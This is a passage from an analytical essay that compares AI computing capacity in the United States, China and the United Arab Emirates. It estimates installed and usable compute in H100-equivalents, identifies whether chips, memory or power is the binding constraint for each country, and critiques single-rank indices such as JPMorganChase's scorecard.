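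A political decision could upset this order. China produces about 79 percent of the world's germanium, which is used in the cores of optical fiber, and it restricted germanium exports in 2023. Goujon and colleagues note that one rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fiber than an ordinary server rack. Tighter restrictions could delay American data centers that already have chips and power.

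The forecast also needs signs that would show it was wrong:

| Sign | Late 2026 | What would count against a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of CXMT's HBM that works | 25–40% | Less than 50% in mid-2027 would make strong Chinese chip production by 2030 less likely |
| AI servers entering China through Southeast Asia | At least $11 billion in 2026 | Little or no fall in 2027 would mean strict enforcement was failing |
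| American time to power | About 24 months at good sites | A longer wait would weaken forecasts that put most new compute in the United States |
| Local moratoriums | More than 300 | Widespread renewals in summer 2027 would have the same effect |
| Memory prices | High | A sustained fall before 2028 would contradict SK Hynix |

Idle equipment is another useful sign. Power or buildings are the binding constraint if chips are sitting unused in warehouses, while a chip shortage is the more likely constraint if powered buildings stand empty.

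Some of these signs give early warning. Huawei needs about five months to turn a wafer of memory into a finished chip, so poor HBM production in early 2027 would reduce its chip output later that year. Trade records are less reliable, because smugglers can change routes and rented chips never cross the Chinese border. A fall in server imports from Malaysia would be good evidence of enforcement only if imports through other countries didn't rise.

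A forecast also has to be compared with a total that uses the same definition. Tao cites an IDC forecast of 2,782 EFLOPS of Chinese AI computing power by 2028, and the official total had reached almost four-fifths of that by June 2026. The two figures may count different machines, so even if the official total passed the forecast before 2028, that wouldn't prove China was building faster than expected.

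## A worked comparison of three countries

The United Arab Emirates has money and electricity but needs American permission to import chips, so it faces a different kind of shortage from the United States and China. France was the other candidate for this comparison. Its best-documented large cluster, run by the AI developer Mistral, has 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). These are equal to only about 31,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), and there is no good estimate of France's total.

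### The procedure

1. Name the purpose and the date.
2. Choose the boundary: location, ownership, use or control.
3. For new capacity, work out how many H100e the available processors, memory and powered sites could each support.
4. Take the smallest of the three and add it to what is already installed.
5. Reduce the total for chips that aren't running and for weak software.
6. If the purpose is a single training run, count only the largest pool of connected chips.

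Steps 3 and 4 apply the minimum rule to new capacity only, because a finished chip already has its memory.

This comparison mainly estimates how much AI work each country can do at the end of 2026 and how much capacity it can add in 2027. It also compares the largest training runs. Capacity is assigned to the country where it is located, because power and building permits are local. If it were assigned by user instead, the Emirates would have almost none, because OpenAI is the expected user of their biggest site.

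### What is installed now

Epoch AI counted about 20 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, and world compute grew by a factor of about 2.6 over the following year. That suggests about 52 million at the end of 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues place about three-quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States, which would be about 39 million.

Pilz and Khan's projected ratio of 11 to 1 by location then gives China about 3.5 million H100e. Adding up known sources gives a similar figure. China had about 1.8 million H100e on its territory at the end of 2025, Huawei's 2026 output adds 0.9 million, and smuggling may add 0.5 million. The total is 3.2 million, not counting any legal imports or chips from smaller Chinese companies.

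China's total is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's range for all Chinese compute ran from about two-thirds to 1.7 times its central estimate. Applying the same spread here gives a range of 2.3 to 6 million. If Nanos and colleagues are right that more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, the true figure is probably in the upper half of that range.

For the Emirates, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) listed no working compute in mid-November. It estimated that the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi would open in December with 253,000 H100e and 200 megawatts of IT power. That date is a guess based on the progress of a similar building in Ajman, which was more than a year late. The latest satellite image of the Abu Dhabi site is from November 2025. The Emirates therefore have between zero and 253,000 H100e at this site. Figures for their other sites are missing.

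New chips take three to six months to install, so only 60 to 80 percent of the world's chips were running at the end of 2025. At the same share, the United States would have 23 to 31 million working H100e. China's figure also needs a reduction for software. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about a fifth worse than its specifications implied, and roughly half of the chips installed in China are Chinese-made. Applying the same installation share and taking off another 10 percent for software leaves China with 1.2 to 4.3 million.

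The central estimates give the United States a lead of about 12 to 1 over China. Uncertainty about China's chips puts the range from 7 to 1 up to 19 to 1. Installation delays probably affect both countries, so they mostly cancel out. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Applying that reduction to all three countries wouldn't change the ratios.

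### What each country can add in 2027

| New capacity each input could support | United States | China | Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 26–59 million H100e | 0.6–3 million | 0.1–0.5 million (finished chips, limited by licenses) |
| Memory | Missing | 0.55–0.8 million | Comes with the chips |
| Powered sites | 19–53 million | About 40 million, going by new power plants | 0–1.8 million |
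| Smallest | 19–53 million | 0.55–0.8 million | 0–0.5 million |

Feith, in an essay for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalent processors in 2026. That equals about 16 million H100e at 8-bit speeds, or 26 million counting the B300's faster 4-bit mode. Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia alone, which also counts 4-bit speed, is 23 million. If three-quarters of the chips stay in the United States and output grows by a factor of 2.2 to 3, American sites would receive 26 to 59 million H100e in 2027.

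The estimates for powered sites use SemiAnalysis's count of 40 American campuses, with more than 24 GW in total due to open in 2027. Some of that power may go to cooling and other overheads, which Epoch AI estimates add 20 to 50 percent to IT power. The low estimate of 19 million H100e assumes 16 GW of IT power and chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The high estimate of 53 million assumes 24 GW of IT power and chips as efficient as those Epoch AI expects in Abu Dhabi by 2028.

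The two American ranges overlap almost completely, so the arithmetic doesn't show which constraint is binding. Anyone who names one from national totals alone is picking convenient values within these ranges. Rental prices and company reports are better evidence, and in 2026 they suggested that the binding constraint was chips.

Morgan Stanley forecasts enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2027 for about 0.4 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. If Huawei also makes as many chips with ordinary memory as it did in 2026, that adds almost 0.4 million H100e. The low estimate assumes that the share of HBM that works is only a quarter all year, instead of the 50 to 70 percent that Morgan Stanley expects by spring.

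Memory is probably the smallest of China's three inputs, but dies could be smaller. In Rhodium Group's low case, Chinese factories make dies for only 1.2 million Ascend chips. At the Ascend 950's speed, that is 0.6 million H100e, less than the high estimate for memory. Smuggled chips would add to these figures.

Power is nowhere near the limit in China. The power plants it added in 2024, running at a fifth of their maximum output, could supply about 40 million H100e at the efficiency of Huawei's site in Horinger. This estimate covers only power. No count of ready buildings is available, but a quarter of the racks around Horinger are empty.

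Epoch AI projects that the Abu Dhabi site will have 1 GW of IT power and 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by January 2028. It also reports that export agreements seem to allow G42, the site's likely chip owner, or the American company Oracle to acquire 100,000 leading Nvidia chips a year. These figures are inconsistent, because adding the remaining 1.77 million H100e with 100,000 chips would require each chip to match almost 18 H100s. A B300 matches 2.3, and the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 matches about four.

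At the B300's speed, 100,000 chips supply about 0.23 million H100e. The table's high estimate assumes each company can buy 100,000 chips, and the low estimate uses the 35,000 that Washington authorized for G42 in 2025. Unless Washington authorizes far more chips, most of the planned gigawatt will have none to power.

War could make the site the constraint in the Emirates. Iran has publicly threatened Stargate UAE, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that even a short war, with a six-month delay, would push returns there 1.7 percent below those in the United States.

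### What would 10 percent more add?

The next table uses the 2027 figures, with one input increased by 10 percent and the others held fixed. "Processors" means processor dies without memory, except in the Emirates, which import finished chips.

| 10 percent more | United States | China | Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 0–5 million H100e | Probably 0, at most 60,000 | 8,000–46,000 |
| HBM | 0–5 million, if wafers and packaging are available | 17,000–40,000, or 0 if dies run short | 0 |
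| Power | 0–5 million | About 0 | 0, unless the site is late |

For China, 10 percent more HBM would raise the year's output of compute by 3 to 5 percent, because about half of that compute comes from chips with ordinary memory. On Morgan Stanley's forecast, the gain in memory bandwidth would be about 7 percent. Ten percent more power would add almost nothing within a year. Extra dies would also add almost nothing, unless Chinese factories do as badly as in Rhodium's low case.

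Finished chips from abroad would be much more useful to China than any single component. They come with memory included, and China has the electricity to run them, so each one adds its full computing capacity.

In the Emirates, 10 percent more licenses would allow another 10,000 chips in the central case, or about 23,000 H100e. More power would add nothing while licenses are the limit. More memory would help only indirectly, by letting Nvidia make more chips for everyone.

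The three inputs in the American column can't all be worth 5 million H100e at once. Under the strict minimum rule, one is worth 1.9 to 5.3 million and the other two are worth nothing. In practice, different companies may be limited by different inputs. If chips limited 70 percent of the new capacity and power limited the rest, 10 percent more chips would increase it by at most 7 percent, and 10 percent more power by at most 3 percent. Even 1.9 million H100e is more than twice what China can make in a year with its own memory.

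The test also bears on the dispute over chip exports. CNAS (2026) argues that every chip exported to competitors such as China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. The argument is strong if chips are the American constraint. If power is the constraint, some of those chips would have sat unused, and exporting them would reduce American computing by less in the short run. China would gain the same amount either way, so the case for restricting exports doesn't depend only on an American chip shortage.

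### The largest pool

The national totals matter much less for a single training run. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100e, and Epoch AI ranks OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, second with 1.019 million. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 and expects another building to raise that to 104,000 in late December.

A conversion by Tech Buzz China and Cunningham supports the Horinger figure. They equate 16,000 Ascend 910Cs with 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full precision. On that basis, Horinger's roughly 105,000 910Cs also come to about 80,000 H100e.

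If chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32 hours on all of Colossus 2 and 24 days at Horinger. Huawei's chips might not reach 30 percent, so the 24-day estimate for China is probably too short. The run would take eight days on the 253,000 H100e expected in Abu Dhabi.

The Emirates would therefore overtake China on this measure as soon as their first two buildings opened, with about three times as much compute in one place. But OpenAI would use the chips, so the pool would count as American if compute were assigned to the country that uses it. The largest pool that an Emirati developer controls is unknown.

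These figures are also a good answer to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who argued on a podcast that China already has enough compute to build leading models and could simply use several times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that its own total for China, 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e, was an incomplete measure. A single cluster with that much compute would be larger than Colossus 2, but Horinger has about 3 percent of that total.

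China may well have bigger pools of compute than Horinger. Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news stories, databases and social media, then studies satellite images and permits. That method works poorly for a site whose owner keeps it out of the news. But even a Chinese cluster five times the size of Horinger would have less than a third of Colossus 2's compute.

### Five measures and what they answer

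| Measure and question | United States | China | Emirates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable compute: how much AI work can the country host? | 23–31 million H100e | 1.2–4.3 million | 0–0.25 million at one site | Extrapolated from 2025 |
| Largest pool: how big a model can one developer train there? | 1.475 million H100e | 81,000 | 253,000, if open | Hidden sites |
| Serving capacity by bandwidth: how much can chips made in 2026 add for users? | 35 million TB per second or more | 3.9 million | 0.9 million, if open | Leaves out other chipmakers |
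| Time to add 1 GW of working compute: how fast can the country expand? | Missing (24 months for the first part of a 100 MW site) | Missing (52 months for 0.35 GW at Horinger) | About 31 months, if chips arrive | Few finished sites of this size |
| Capability lag: how good are the best models? | Leader | 6–9 months | Missing | Depends on the tests |

In the bandwidth row, the American figure is based on the assumptions that every Nvidia chip made in 2026 has at least the B300's 8 terabytes (TB) per second and that three-quarters of those chips go to the United States. China's figure is the total for Huawei's expected chips, whatever the source of their memory. On these figures, the United States leads China by about 9 to 1 in bandwidth, compared with about 20 to 1 in calculation speed for the same chips. The Emirates' figure is based on the assumption that the first two buildings contain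 B300s.

The row for time to add a gigawatt has the weakest evidence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues counted only the months until a 100 MW site starts operating, and reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. The first 147 MW at OpenAI's Abilene site came online in 13 months, so the fastest American projects are much quicker than the median. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing at Horinger to October 2023 and expects 351 MW there by February 2028. Slow chip supply could explain that pace as easily as slow construction. The Emirati figure is a projection, and a gigawatt site without chips wouldn't count as working compute.

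The estimate of China's capability lag comes from Freedom Frequency. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end and links the threat to China's ambitions to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The Emirates have their own model developers, but this comparison has no similar estimate for them.

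Announced projects do not belong in any of these rows. In July 2026 Air Street Press was tracking about 2.1 million Nvidia chips in its newest category of systems, of which just under 5 percent were working and 80 percent were only announced. Its count of working chips, about 100,000, is much too low, since Abilene alone had an estimated 100,000 in December 2025. But its warning against relying on announcements is sound. The list includes up to 600,000 chips for Humain in Saudi Arabia, about 17 times as many as the US government authorized for the company in 2025.

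### Does the procedure change the order?

| Basis | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | United States | China | Emirates |
| Electricity generation | China | United States | Emirates |
| Usable compute | United States | China | Emirates |
| Largest pool by location | United States | Emirates, if open | China |

The procedure ranks the three countries by total AI work in the same order as a simple chip count, because the gaps between them are too large for any of the adjustments to reverse. The procedure is more useful for identifying what each country should add next, which a chip count doesn't show.

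This order differs from one based on electricity generation. China generates two and a half times as much electricity as the United States but can use very little of it for AI. Even data center capacity is a poor substitute for usable compute. JPMorganChase gives figures of 53.7 GW for the United States and 31.9 GW for China. The ratio is only 1.7 to 1 because these figures include data centers of every kind. The whole Middle East has 1.1 GW, which the Abu Dhabi campus will nearly double if it reaches 1 GW.

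### JPMorganChase's leading indicators

JPMorganChase's May 2026 framework compares countries on seven dimensions: policy, hardware, models and software, finance, energy, socioeconomics, and military and security. A scorecard rates which country has the advantage in each and where that advantage is heading. Short watchlists cover developments that could change the result, on the view that a change in China's grid or in American permitting will affect AI years before it shows up in benchmark results.

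This framework is a good way to look ahead, and it includes things the five measures leave out, such as whether AI companies can earn enough to keep building. A diagram also shows how the dimensions depend on one another, with energy powering compute and finance paying for laboratories.

But the scorecard relies on the authors' judgment, as they acknowledge, and can't be used to calculate what happens when one input runs short. China has a growing advantage in energy supply, which the scorecard counts in its favor, but the 10 percent test suggests that more energy would add almost nothing to China's AI capacity in 2027.

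The hardware watchlist has a similar problem. It tracks US export controls and China's attempts to make advanced chips without the best lithography machines or to develop its own machines. JPMorgan's analysts expect Chinese lithography to pose no competitive threat to the Dutch leader ASML for at least a decade, so this indicator may barely change for years. Memory is in the framework's list of hardware but not on the watchlist. The share of Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips that work would be a better sign of how many AI chips China can make next year.

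The watchlists also set no dates or thresholds. "Whether the United States tightens or relaxes export controls" is worth watching, but two readers could see the same new rule and disagree about whether it changed the scorecard.

A wide framework also makes errors harder to notice. JPMorganChase says that up to 80 percent of China's data centers may be idle, citing a March 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review. AIwire's account of that investigation applied the figure only to newly built computing resources, a much smaller group. Treating 80 percent of compute as idle in step 5 would put China's usable compute at 20 percent of what is installed, compared with about 71 percent at the official utilization rate.

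### Is one rank easier to use?

A minister, investor or journalist may not have time for five measures with ranges and gaps. One rank is easy to remember and to compare from year to year. A set of measures also lets people pick whichever one suits them, such as China's electricity to alarm Washington or Colossus 2 to reassure it. JPMorganChase itself ends with an overall judgment that the United States has a meaningful but fragile lead.

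A single rank is enough when the measures agree. The United States is first in every row of the table with enough data to tell, so a reader who only wants to know which of the three countries leads needs only that rank. Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 also works well for a rough argument about the size of the American lead, and it falls inside the range of 7 to 19.

A single rank leaves out too much to show which country comes second or what a country should buy. China is second in usable compute but may already be third in the size of its largest compute pool. A combined index would resolve that difference with weights that most readers would never see. It is better to choose the question, and therefore the measure, before looking at the figures, because that makes it much harder to pick a convenient number.

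A ranking also doesn't help a country decide what to spend money on. China would rank second whether it needed memory-chip factories or power plants, but only the factories would add much to its AI capacity in 2027.
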